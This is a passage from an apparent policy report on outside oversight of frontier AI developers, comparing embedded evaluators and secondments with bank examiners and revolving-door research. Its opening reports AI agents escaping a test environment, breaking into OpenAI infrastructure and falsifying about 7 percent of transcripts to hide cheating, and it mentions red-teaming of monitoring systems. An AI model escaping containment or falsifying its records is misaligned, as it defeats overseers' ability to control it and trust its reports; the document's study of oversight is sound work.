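The investigation afterwards shows how far invited access falls short of an examiner's rights. OpenAI limited it to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the warning signs in May and a later episode in which agents broke into OpenAI's own infrastructure. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, thought this was probably more important for judging how serious the incident was, according to a New York Times report republished by The Indian Express. The investigators could not run the research model, and OpenAI could redact unpublished information from their report. METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise.

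OpenAI first invited the investigators for two days, then asked them back twice, for six days in total. At first they had about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the last visit they received 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, some of which they had already seen. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, said their view of the incident "changed in big ways" over the six days. If OpenAI had not invited them back, they would have had to publish conclusions based on the narrower selection.

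Even the full transcripts were not entirely reliable, because agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7 percent of them while experimenting with ways to hide cheating. METR also acknowledged that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in the future had affected its judgment calls in drafting and editing the report, though it stands by its conclusions. Bank examiners have less reason to worry about this because banks must let them back in.

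### Security, secrecy and cost

Developers have good reasons to limit access. Anyone who stole a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, could run it without the developer's safeguards. A tester who sees only the model's word probabilities may still be able to work out details of its design. Knowledge of how to get past the safeguards would help attackers, and evaluators who work for several companies might carry ideas from one to another.

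Most of these risks call for controls on how outsiders get access, and testers can study the model without taking the weights away. Charnock and colleagues suggest accounts that expire automatically, records of everything testers do, and interfaces that return selected internal data while the model stays on the developer's servers. For the most sensitive work, outsiders can work on the company's premises. Researchers who reviewed OpenAI's monitoring system in July and August 2026 had an escort and used company devices that never left the building, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

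A company that supplies the room and the computer for an on-site inspection may be able to watch the evaluator's tests and learn how to pass them next time. Brundage and colleagues therefore want test environments that also keep the developer from seeing what the evaluator is doing. One such system has been tried with Anthropic and the UK institute, but only on small models that were not in commercial use.

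Trade secrets are a weaker reason to refuse access than to limit publication. Bank examiners routinely read the confidential records of competing banks, and the public sees almost none of them. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar division for AI, in which the company's directors and in some cases a regulator would get a full report, and everyone else would get a shorter version. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI employee, argued in the same New York Times report that safety assessors already get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about their intellectual property.

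Cost is a stronger objection. If third-level audits cost $3 million per developer each year, auditing five developers would cost $15 million, more than the budget of the US center that tests frontier models. Developers could pay instead, as companies pay their financial auditors, but an auditor who depends on a client's fees may be too lenient. Developers also have to spare staff to answer questions, and a 20-day evaluation may delay a release or cover a version the developer has since changed.

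The breach suggests another objection, which is that giving more organisations models with reduced safeguards could create more places from which agents might escape. OpenAI was running the agents with reduced safeguards to measure what they could do, and its test environment failed. Every outside laboratory that runs a powerful model in this way needs its own secure test environment. This is a reason to send a few evaluators to the developer rather than send the model to many evaluators, though the developer's own environment must then be secure.

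These objections are much stronger for some kinds of access than for others. Incident records and security alerts expose far less than a model's weights, are easy to share, and would have given an overseer the best chance of catching the Hugging Face danger early. Evaluators need access to a model's internals mainly to test whether it hides its behaviour, and they can do much of that work on the developer's premises. A government that cannot yet get full access could start by requiring developers to report every serious containment failure promptly, including those involving unreleased models.

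## Secondments and evaluators placed inside companies

Records contain only part of what a company's staff know. An engineer who has run large training jobs can tell which odd log entries matter, and someone who works nearby can ask her about them the same day. Several proposals for AI oversight therefore involve moving people rather than documents. They differ in which organization's employees move and whom they work for during the placement.

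A secondment is a temporary posting to another organisation, which directs the person's work until they return to their employer. A developer can lend an engineer to an AI safety institute, or an institute can lend a tester to a developer. A bank examiner stationed in a bank's offices is not on secondment, because her agency directs her work throughout. An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside a developer, with continuing access close to that of an employee. The evaluator's position is similar to the examiner's, but without an agency's legal powers.

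| Arrangement | What knowledge moves | Who pays | Whom the person answers to | Where loyalty may slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company staff lent to the overseer | Current technical skill; on return, knowledge of how the overseer works | The company, the overseer or both, by agreement | The overseer, until the posting ends | They will return to the company and may go easy on it |
| Overseer's staff lent to the company | How the company builds its products and makes decisions | Usually the overseer | The company's managers, until the posting ends | They may adopt the company's outlook, or stay there |
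| Overseers stationed at the company | Continuing information about that company | The overseer, sometimes from fees charged to the industry | The overseer throughout | They may come to see the company's staff as their colleagues |

### Borrowed experts

*Bridging the Expertise Gap*, von Knebel's policy brief for the Canadian research institute Mila, describes several government secondment schemes. The British civil service brings in finance professionals, Singapore exchanges staff with private companies in both directions, and Canada wants to place 50 leaders from technology, finance, science and other fields in its public service. These general schemes show that secondments are practical, but not that seconded staff can help supervise their own employer.

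An engineer seconded from a frontier developer would be valuable to the small US center that tests AI models, but her assignments could create conflicts of interest. She would be judging colleagues she will soon rejoin if she tested her employer's models, and she would see secrets her employer would like to have if she tested a rival's. Because there are so few frontier developers, these conflicts rule out much of the center's most important work. She could more safely help to design tests, secure the test computers or study models that anyone can download.

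Von Knebel warns that borrowed expertise can deepen an agency's dependence on industry unless the agency retains what it learned. Suppose a developer lends an institute three engineers for a year, and they build the institute's main test of models' hacking ability. After they leave, the permanent staff can run the test but can't adapt it to the next generation of models, so the institute has to ask for more engineers. The developer can refuse, which gives it influence over the institute. Pairing each borrowed engineer with a permanent employee would reduce the risk, especially if that employee had to modify and run the test unaided before the engineer left.

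When an institute lends permanent employees to a developer, they bring back what they learned, unless they take better-paid jobs there. But a small institute has few people to spare, and those it would most like to send are probably the ones it needs for the next evaluation.

### Examiners inside the banks

Finance has much more experience with stationed examiners, and the best-known evidence comes from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. In 2009 its president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a professor at Columbia Business School, to examine what had gone wrong with its supervision before the financial crisis. Beim interviewed its staff and found that many were afraid to contradict their superiors. Findings required so much internal agreement that they were often weakened. He also found that supervisors deferred to the banks, which they relied on for information. One employee told him,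 "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in."

Beim recommended hiring people who would speak up. In late 2011 the New York Fed hired Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, and assigned her to its team at Goldman Sachs. The New York Fed dismissed her seven months later. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings and conversations, which the news organisation ProPublica and the radio programme This American Life reported on in September 2014.

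Some of the recordings concern a deal in which Goldman temporarily held shares belonging to Santander, a Spanish bank, which helped Santander look better capitalised. The senior supervisor on the team called the deal "legal but shady". The team raised it gently with Goldman, and one official worried afterwards that too much criticism might discourage the bank from disclosing such things in future. Segarra also concluded that Goldman had no proper firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest. Her superior disagreed and pressed her to change her conclusion, but she refused and lost her job soon afterwards.

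The New York Fed said it had dismissed her for poor performance, and it rejected her allegations about its supervision. A federal judge threw out her lawsuit on legal grounds, without deciding whether the team had gone easy on Goldman. The recordings cover one team for a few months, and journalists chose the excerpts that the public heard. But the conduct they captured is hard to explain by a capability gap, at least in the case of Santander, because the examiners had the information and understood the deal well enough to dislike it.

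The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later reviewed how well the bank regulators protected themselves against this problem, reporting on the Federal Reserve in 2017 and the OCC in 2019. Both agencies had relevant policies, but the auditors found weaknesses in how they carried them out. At the OCC, these included gaps in the records of how examiners reached their decisions. Without such records, a reviewer can't tell whether examiners softened a finding because the bank supplied new evidence or because it complained. The auditors did not measure how often examiners favoured the banks.

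### Capture by shared outlook

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator serves the firms it regulates over the public. It can come from material incentives, such as the hope of a job, but also from a shared outlook. According to Von Knebel, the second kind can develop when regulators see people in the industry as members of their own group, defer to them because of their status, or form relationships with them that create loyalty. An examiner who has lunch with a bank's risk managers every day may start to find their explanations reasonable without wanting anything from them.

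Beim's findings also fit Tarullo's view that examiners are timid mainly because of incentives within their own agency. An examiner who is afraid of her boss will go easy on a bank even if she has no sympathy for its staff, so keeping examiners at a distance from banks would do little to make them less timid.

Wills lists the main remedies that financial supervisors have tried, including rotating examiners between firms at least every five years. A new examiner has no friendships to protect and may question practices that her predecessor had stopped noticing, but she also has to learn how the firm works from scratch. If capture can set in within three weeks, as an employee told Beim, five years is far too long to wait.

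Supervisors can also work away from the firm, as the New York Fed's teams were increasingly doing by 2014. British regulators generally don't station staff at banks, while the OCC does. Working off-site reduces social contact, but it also makes supervisors less likely to hear something informally.

Comparing several firms on one issue seems more promising, because supervisors can do it without giving up their contact with any of them. Supervisors who see only Goldman may accept its account of its conflicts policy, but reading the equivalent policies at six banks would let them tell whether Goldman's is unusually thin. That comparison might have settled Segarra's dispute. This works badly when every firm has the same weakness, because a bad practice then looks normal.

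Agencies can also ask outside officials to review a team's conclusions, or appoint a devil's advocate to argue against them. Both remedies work only if the reviewer can make a finding tougher. The New York Fed had plenty of internal discussion before the crisis, but by Beim's account much of it made findings milder. There is little good evidence on how much any of these remedies reduces capture.

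### The pledges of September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. Embedding independent evaluators was the first step in his plan, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, and he committed Anthropic to it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that his company would do the same. On 29 September six companies signed a White House accord that included a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) notes that the steps in the accord are voluntary.

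Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, has a more ambitious proposal in which outside evaluators would permanently oversee each developer as a whole, rather than one model at a time. A few of them would join the company's internal chat, read its logs, sit in its cafeteria and ask its executives for meetings. He argues that many of the worst risks begin with decisions about how to set up training runs, long before there is a product to test. The Hugging Face breach supports his argument because it mostly involved an unreleased model.

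Leicht prefers independent organisations to government officials for this work because the organisations already have the expertise and could serve whichever department ends up in charge of AI policy. He also considers them less intrusive than officials posted inside private companies. Developers' employees trust them, he writes, but would stop talking in a chat channel if experts from the National Security Agency joined it.

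But the New York Fed's examiners also softened their criticism to keep receiving information. Leicht accepts that evaluators may grow too close to their hosts. He suggests rotating them and building up more organisations, and he expects evaluators to become more demanding once the government requires companies to admit them. A guaranteed right of entry would remove their fear of being shut out but not their deference, since the examiners at Goldman had such a right and were still deferential.

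### Anthropic's evaluators

Anthropic first named the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, to lead the work. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that the two companies already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Anthropic's own requirements, as Clubic summarises them, include that evaluators hold no shares in the company and do not depend on it financially. It is hard to see how Accenture meets the second requirement.

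The arrangement with METR, a non-profit, comes closer to the September pledge. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as its own risk assessment teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's employees may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on the same risks. The METR employees cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models, though Clubic reports that Anthropic will generally try to share design details when there is a strong enough reason.

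METR can publish its assessments of risks, incidents and company practices, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed beforehand, but METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. These terms look better than what the companies originally wanted. *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* cites an earlier Reuters report from the same week that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish.

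Anthropic has set up three tiers of evaluators. Those in the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval before they publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is in this tier and is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, but Anthropic can remove material, and they may challenge the removals. The top tier adds employee-like access, and METR is the only evaluator in it.

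Anthropic compares the scheme with the examiners whom regulators place in large banks, though it admits that the parallel is imperfect. One difference is that METR's team is less able to compare firms. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the embedded team sees, a restriction meant to protect Anthropic's secrets. If METR placed a second team inside another developer under the same rule, the two teams could not share what they learned. Bank examiners work for one agency that holds confidential information on many banks, so their superiors can compare the banks.

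A limited comparison is still possible when evaluators do similar work at different companies and publish the results. METR has done this with the systems developers use to monitor their own AI agents. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's monitoring systems, and later a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research spent three weeks on OpenAI's. The evaluators found previously unknown vulnerabilities at both companies.

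It is too early to judge what the new access adds. METR published reviews of two parts of Anthropic's August risk report in October and November, but it had reviewed earlier reports without being embedded. A better test will come when METR finds a serious problem that Anthropic does not want published.

### OpenAI's assessors

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, assessors will get some of the resources OpenAI's own researchers use, depending on what each assessment needs, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with the staff responsible. The terms, which the blogger thezvi sets out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, are narrower than METR's at Anthropic.

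| Assessor | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether safeguards would notice | Four months; restrictions on publishing what employees say |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | One training run; a broader review of monitoring awaits agreement on its scope |
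| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own behaviour tests | Six weeks at first; no public results on models used only internally |
| Goodfire | Analysis of models' internals to monitor and correct training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

The chosen assessors are credible, and thezvi welcomes their work but says it does not fulfil Altman's promise. They cannot access OpenAI's internal chat, and none of them will check whether the company follows its own safety rules. Goodfire's role looks more like contract work than oversight. OpenAI calls this work a first phase and plans further embedded work. Transluce expects to return for about eight weeks in early 2027 with broader access.

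OpenAI also keeps considerable control over the people involved. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases the company can approve each member of an assessor's team and choose which employees the team may talk to. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the terms Apollo announced support much of the article's criticism. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

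There is a case for that rule, since employees can be wrong and an assessor shouldn't print rumours. But combined with OpenAI's choice of interviewees, it makes interviews a weak check on the company. The New York Fed's practice of asking several people the same question works only if the examiners choose whom to ask. METR had proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff.

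Employees also have to feel safe talking to evaluators. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, and the dismissals could have that effect even if he is wrong about why he lost his job. US law protects bank employees from retaliation if they report possible violations to a regulator, but evaluators who enter a company by private agreement can't offer its staff that protection.

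Examiners who spend years at a bank may start to think like bankers. Apollo's and Transluce's teams will leave OpenAI before a similar change is likely, but they have little time to learn how the company works, and they depend on its goodwill for another invitation, as METR did after the Hugging Face breach. Rotating evaluators every few years would not solve these problems.

### Who can stop a dangerous project

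None of these evaluators can halt a training run or a release. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) found no frontier developer that had said who outside the company could stop anything. They argue that Anthropic's plan leaves out three things that make bank supervision work. First, a bank can't stop paying a supervisor it disagrees with. Second, the supervisor can escalate in known steps, from a question to a warning to an order. Third, the supervisor can ultimately take action against the bank, for example by freezing a product or blocking a dividend.

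The first of these is the easiest to supply without a law. Anthropic has discussed pilots with non-profits that would use their own money, and METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to mid-August. But donors can lose interest, and few evaluators have raised that much. Rosenbacke and colleagues would rather have developers pay into a common fund run by an independent body, so that no company pays its own evaluators.

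They also propose that developers give evaluators a contractual power to stop actions on a short published list, such as starting a training run above a certain size, releasing a model above a certain level of capability, or letting autonomous agents operate outside a closed test environment. An evaluator would first take a concern to a named executive, then to the board and then to the independent body, with a deadline at each stage.

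A contract could start sooner than a law, but a company might break it and accept the legal cost, or decline to renew it, so Rosenbacke and colleagues want legislation to follow. An evaluator who could stop a project worth billions would also face far more pressure than one who writes reports. Even a public authority may hold back. Switzerland's financial regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but not the strongest, before the bank collapsed in 2023.

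Leicht would leave the power to stop a developer with the government. Evaluators would have a direct line to officials, who could call the developer and ask it to pause or to let investigators in. He doubts that this is entirely constitutional but expects companies to comply, because they don't want to antagonise the White House. The plan would at least connect people who can see a danger with people who might be able to stop it, but whether anyone called the developer would depend on who the officials were at the time. Leicht says he would prefer a law if Congress could pass one in time.

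Leicht's plan could also create the dependence that von Knebel warns about. If a government relies on METR to report what is happening inside Anthropic, it gets METR's conclusions without learning how to reach them itself. Officials may then be unable to tell a careful report from one skewed in the developer's favor. Leicht concedes that the government will need some ability to oversee the evaluators itself, though he thinks this is easier than overseeing the training of frontier models. One way to build that ability would be to second government testers to the evaluators' teams, so that some of the people who learn how a developer works later return to a public agency. Developers would have to agree to let the testers in, and the agency would have to retain them afterwards.

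## Hiring from industry and the revolving door

An agency that wants to keep expertise has to employ the experts itself. In frontier AI, many people with the right experience work for the developers, and anyone an agency trains can earn far more by joining one. Critics have long blamed weak financial regulation on the revolving door, the movement of staff between regulators and the firms they regulate. They mainly worry that officials will be lenient with a future employer, though a firm might also want to hire the official who was toughest on it.

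### Three predictions

Three theories make different predictions about a bank examiner who hopes to work for a bank later. The quid pro quo theory predicts that she might overlook problems so that a grateful bank offers her a job. The human capital theory predicts that she will be tough, because toughness shows that she knows her subject. The regulatory schooling theory predicts that she will favour complicated rules, because banks pay well for people who can explain them.

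| Theory | What the official can offer an employer | Expected enforcement before a move |
|---|---|---|
| Quid pro quo | Favours and contacts | Weaker, especially towards the future employer |
| Human capital | Skill | Tougher, especially where employers can see it |
| Regulatory schooling | Knowledge of the rules | Intense, under complex rules; many officials join and leave at such times |

The schooling theory is plausible because new rules create jobs for people who know them. Osborn reports in *Defections give new life to revolving-door debate* that the reforms after the 2008 crisis led banks, consultants and law firms to seek out regulatory staff. If the theory is right, the revolving door harms the public by making rules needlessly complex, even if no official is lenient.

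The same person can also behave in more than one of these ways. An examiner could be strict with nine banks to build a reputation and lenient with the tenth because it has hinted at a job.

### Bank regulators and SEC lawyers

Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, used CVs from a professional networking site to trace the careers of about 34,000 people who had worked for federal or state bank regulators. They counted each regulator's most severe formal actions, such as cease-and-desist orders, by state and year, and compared the counts with the numbers of people joining and leaving. They used these totals because the CVs did not show how anyone had treated a particular bank.

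If officials earned industry jobs by being lenient, fewer should leave for the private sector when enforcement is intense. Lucca and colleagues found that more left at such times, and that the number joining regulators rose even more. This fits the schooling theory better than quid pro quo, but the test is weak, as they acknowledge. Banks under enforcement orders need staff who understand them, and may hire former regulators however they behaved in office. Statewide totals could also hide a few corrupt bargains among many honest departures.

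deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes?*, could look at individuals because court records name the lawyers on each case. They followed 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. About 31 percent later joined private law firms. The measures of toughness were the damages the SEC collected, whether the lawyer referred the case for criminal prosecution, and whether the lawyer charged the company's chief executive.

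Lawyers who left for law firms won larger damages in cases that involved damages, but otherwise did not differ from their colleagues. The result was clearer for lawyers who joined firms that often defend clients against the SEC. Compared with lawyers who joined a middling firm on this measure, those who joined one at the 75th percentile had won 28 percent higher damages, and their cases were 6.8 percent more likely to involve criminal proceedings and 7.4 percent more likely to involve charges against the chief executive. The human capital theory predicts this, although the specialist firms may have hired the best lawyers. deHaan and colleagues tried to adjust for ability, using law school, experience and the likelihood of leaving, and got similar results.

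They also found some signs of favours. Lawyers who later joined specialist firms were weaker on some measures if they worked in Washington, close to the SEC's leaders, or if their future firm employed many former SEC staff. In both cases, contacts might have been worth more to an employer than courtroom skill.

The study covers only cases in which the SEC filed charges, so it can't detect a lawyer who drops a case before then. Michael Smallberg of the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, told The New York Times that his group had found contacts between current and former SEC employees long before cases reached litigation. deHaan and colleagues looked for indirect evidence of dropped cases by examining cases with heavy press coverage, which lawyers would have found hard to drop. Enforcement in those cases was no different, but that is weak evidence about obscure cases,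 where a favour would be safest.

SEC lawyers who had come from private law firms were no softer or tougher than their colleagues. This result is relevant to agencies that recruit from industry, but the sample was small, and lawyers from private firms do not usually own stakes in the companies they will prosecute.

### Rating analysts who join the companies they rated

Credit rating agencies are private companies that grade how likely borrowers are to repay. Their analysts aren't regulators, but they judge companies that might later hire them. Their grades are public and can be checked against whether the borrowers repaid.

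Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016), in *Revolving doors on Wall Street*, studied analysts who left rating agencies for companies they had rated, using job moves that American agencies must disclose under a 2010 law. They compared each analyst's ratings with those of a benchmark agency. If two agencies give a company the same grade and one raises it shortly before its analyst joins the company, the other agency's unchanged grade suggests that the company itself did not improve.

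Cornaggia and colleagues found that credit rating analysts inflated their future employers' ratings before moving to those companies. These ratings also became less informative when compared with market measures of credit quality. The same analysts did not inflate their ratings of other companies. This is more direct evidence of favours than the studies of bank regulators and SEC lawyers offer, because it identifies both the analyst and the company that benefited.

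There is less evidence on whether regulators also do such favours. Von Knebel notes that commissioners who later took industry jobs became more supportive of the industry in their final year in office. According to Lucca and colleagues, that evidence comes from the US telecommunications regulator.

Another study of rating analysts shows how favours and toughness can coexist. *The Job Rating Game* (Kempf, 2019) followed 245 Moody's analysts who issued 24,406 ratings of bundled loans and similar securities between 2000 and 2009. Kempf measured accuracy by how much a separate Moody's team later corrected each rating. Analysts who were one standard deviation more accurate than their peers were 78 percent more likely to move to a prestigious investment bank.

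Good analysts may get better jobs even if the prospect of a job doesn't affect their work, so Kempf compared each analyst's work when a move to a bank was more or less likely, for instance because banks had started hiring more. When the chance of a move rose by one standard deviation, accuracy improved by 38 to 44 percent, so the hope of a banking job apparently made analysts work harder.

But optimism about a particular bank's deals raised an analyst's chance of getting a job at that bank, while general optimism did not. ProMarket reports that Kempf thinks analysts rarely rate a future employer before they move. The revolving door can therefore have a good effect on average even when a few important judgments are corrupt.

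### What happens at firms that hire former regulators

Shive and Forster's *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (2017) examines the firms that hire former regulators, using the employment histories of executives at American financial firms from 2001 to 2015. According to *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*, 31 percent of the 994 publicly traded firms in the sample had at least one director or senior executive who had worked for a regulator.

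Shive and Forster found that when a firm announced it was hiring a former regulator, its share price rose by an average of 0.6 percent relative to its industry. Investors might have expected lighter treatment from the regulator or better risk management. The firm did become safer. In the quarter after the hire, the firm-specific volatility of its share price fell by about 7.5 percent of its average level, and the firm borrowed less relative to its size. Neither change followed when a firm hired someone from an agency that did not regulate it.

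They also checked whether regulators punished a firm less often or less heavily in the two years before and after a hire, and found little sign of it. But they could count only public actions, and most supervisory criticism of banks is confidential, so the study could not detect an examiner withholding a notice as a favour. Its results are therefore stronger evidence that firms want expertise than that favours are rare.

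### Why the findings differ

These studies mostly address different questions, so it is not surprising that their findings differ. Lucca and colleagues measure the average behaviour of large agencies, which would not reveal leniency towards a single bank. deHaan and colleagues measure effort in public court cases. Cornaggia and colleagues look for favours where they are most likely, between an analyst and the company about to hire her.

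Who later hires the official also matters. A law firm that defends clients against the SEC wants someone who is good at fighting cases, and it gets more business when the SEC is aggressive. A company that depends on its credit rating has no such reason to prefer a tough analyst.

AI evaluators seem closer to the rating analysts. Their most likely future employers are the companies whose models they test, and there are only about five frontier developers. A severe report on one developer might impress the other four, but an evaluator who annoys several of them would have few left to work for. Evaluators' conclusions also depend more on judgment than a count of defaults does, and a developer can contest them for months.

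Publishing detailed test results would let other experts check the work, making skill more visible and favours to developers easier to spot. The US testing center no longer publishes such results, which weakens one incentive for its staff to be rigorous.

None of these studies provides much evidence about the leaders who set an agency's priorities. The study by deHaan and colleagues excluded the SEC's senior officials. *Revolving Elites* (Cox and Thomas, 2019) calls the research on the SEC's enforcement staff inconclusive.

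### How KPMG got its inspectors' plans

An employee who leaves a regulator can also take its secrets to a new employer. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects firms that audit American public companies. It picks a sample of each firm's audits and keeps the choice secret until shortly before the inspection, because a firm that knew which audits would be inspected could tidy them up first.

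KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, had done badly in these inspections. In 2015 it hired Brian Sweet, a PCAOB official, who brought confidential inspection material with him. According to the SEC, KPMG's leaders asked him which audits the board would examine. A second PCAOB employee, Cynthia Holder, joined KPMG soon afterwards and kept in touch with Jeffrey Wada, a former colleague who was still at the board. Wada, who was seeking a job at KPMG, passed her lists of planned inspections. The firm used one of the lists to review and improve audit files before the inspectors saw them.

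In early 2017 a KPMG partner learned of the leak and reported it, and the firm told the authorities. In 2019 KPMG paid $50 million to settle SEC charges over the stolen plans and over separate cheating by its staff on training exams.

None of the three theories covers this case well. Sweet and Holder did not need to be lenient while they worked for the board. Looking for a fall in enforcement would not have revealed the leak, because the inspectors could have stayed as strict as ever after KPMG altered what they would inspect. Wada's hopes of a job fit quid pro quo, but he offered information rather than leniency.

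AI testing depends on secrecy in the same way. A developer that obtained an institute's private test questions could train its model to answer them safely without changing how it behaves elsewhere. A departing tester could remember which tasks the institute relies on, even if she copied no files. Institutes can limit the damage by replacing tests often, keeping any one employee from seeing them all, and cutting off an employee's access as soon as she starts talking to a developer about a job. A long ban on working for developers would also help, but only if the tests go out of date before the ban ends.

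### Freedom from civil-service pay

Better pay makes industry jobs less attractive by comparison, without restricting anyone. Most US federal employees are on a common pay scale, which leaves agencies little room to compete for scarce skills. The Federal Reserve sets its own pay. In 1989, after the savings and loan crisis, Congress gave the other federal bank regulators the same freedom and told them to keep pay comparable across agencies. These agencies also raise their own money, mainly through charges on banks, so they could afford higher salaries.

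Congress did not allow the SEC to match the bank regulators' pay until 2002. About a third of the SEC's staff had left between 1998 and 2000, according to the Government Accountability Office, and many lawyers and accountants could earn more at the bank regulators without leaving government. Unlike those agencies, the SEC still depends on an annual vote by Congress for its budget, so it can offer higher salaries only if Congress funds them.

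Higher pay has not been enough to keep staff. Lucca and colleagues found that about 88 percent of those who became bank regulators in 1988 stayed in regulation for at least three years, compared with 64 percent of those who started two decades later. Better educated staff left sooner. The agencies were free to set pay for most of that time, but pay in finance was also rising, and nobody knows how many more would have left on ordinary salaries.

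Financial supervisors also lost more staff to the private sector in good times, when banks were hiring. AI institutes are trying to expand during an extraordinary AI boom, which is about the hardest time to recruit.

Ordinary federal salaries are capped at a little under $200,000 a year, though senior staff at the SEC and the bank regulators can earn considerably more. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute advertised technical jobs at up to about £145,000. In the top grade, more than half of that pay came from a special allowance for technical talent. The Wall Street Journal reported late that year that OpenAI's share awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee. No plausible civil-service exemption would close that gap, but one could help an institute compete with the universities, non-profits and ordinary technology companies that many of its recruits will be comparing it with.

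Without a bigger budget, though, an institute that pays each person more can employ fewer people.

### Moves between AI institutes and developers

From the start, governments have hired people from AI developers. The British institute hired Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as its chief scientist, and Jade Leung, formerly of OpenAI, as its chief technology officer. In 2024 the American institute made Paul Christiano, another former OpenAI researcher, its head of AI safety. Elizabeth Kelly, the American institute's first director, moved the other way, joining Anthropic in 2025. These moves are too few to test any of the theories.

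In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, to lead the US center. Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026), which relays a Washington Post report based on anonymous sources, says he started on a Monday and the White House forced him out that Thursday. Officials were concerned about his time at Anthropic, which was in a bitter dispute with the administration, so the case had little to do with leniency. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that he was still being onboarded. The department said only that it had decided to move in a different direction.

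His successor, Chris Fall, had been a vice president at the research non-profit MITRE, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*. After Fall resigned in July, an official told ExecutiveGov that the department had always meant his appointment to be temporary.

An agency can set general rules about shares or former employers, but it can't do much to protect a candidate from a political quarrel with a company she has already left. Other researchers thinking of giving up a developer's salary will have noticed how quickly Burns lost the job.

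### Rules on shares and cooling-off

American bank regulators generally forbid their examiners to own shares in banks. Employees of the US AI center come under the general federal conflict-of-interest law, which is looser. They may own shares in a company but may not take part in government work that would affect the shares' value, with some exceptions for small holdings. The law also bars them from work affecting a company with which they are negotiating for a job. Federal employees must normally stay out of matters involving a former employer for one year, unless their agency decides otherwise.

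Cooling-off rules restrict what officials can do after they leave an agency. For one year after leaving, senior SEC officials may not personally appear before the agency for a client. They can still join a law firm immediately and advise its clients behind the scenes, as POGO's *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm* points out about Robert Khuzami, a former head of SEC enforcement. Former SEC employees must also disclose when they represent a client before the agency within two years of leaving. More than 400 of them filed almost 2,000 such disclosures between 2001 and 2010, according to POGO's *Dangerous Liaisons* (2013).

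Senior bank examiners face a stricter but narrower rule. If they were a bank's senior examiner for at least two of their last twelve months in government, they can't work for that bank for one year after leaving. Congress passed this rule in 2004, after a money-laundering scandal involving Riggs Bank, which had hired its former examiner in charge.

Britain and the EU review departing officials' new jobs case by case. For up to two years after leaving, British civil servants may need permission to take a new job. European Commission officials must report new jobs for two years. An AI institute could use either system to impose conditions on a move to a developer, but candidates can't know before joining how strict those conditions will be.

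Sheila Bair, who chaired the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation during the 2008 crisis, wanted a lifetime ban on regulators working for institutions they had regulated, according to PBS. Lucca and colleagues caution that limits on moving between banks and regulators could make it even harder to attract able people, as Chicago Booth's *How “Revolving Doors” between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight* reports. Kempf's results suggest that a broad ban would also remove the incentive that made rating analysts more accurate. She expects less harm from a narrow ban on joining companies an analyst recently rated.

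### A researcher with unvested shares

Suppose a US institute wants to hire a researcher from a frontier developer to test models for hacking ability. It offers $190,000 a year. She owns $2 million of the developer's shares outright and has another $3 million in unvested shares, which she will receive over three years only if she stays.

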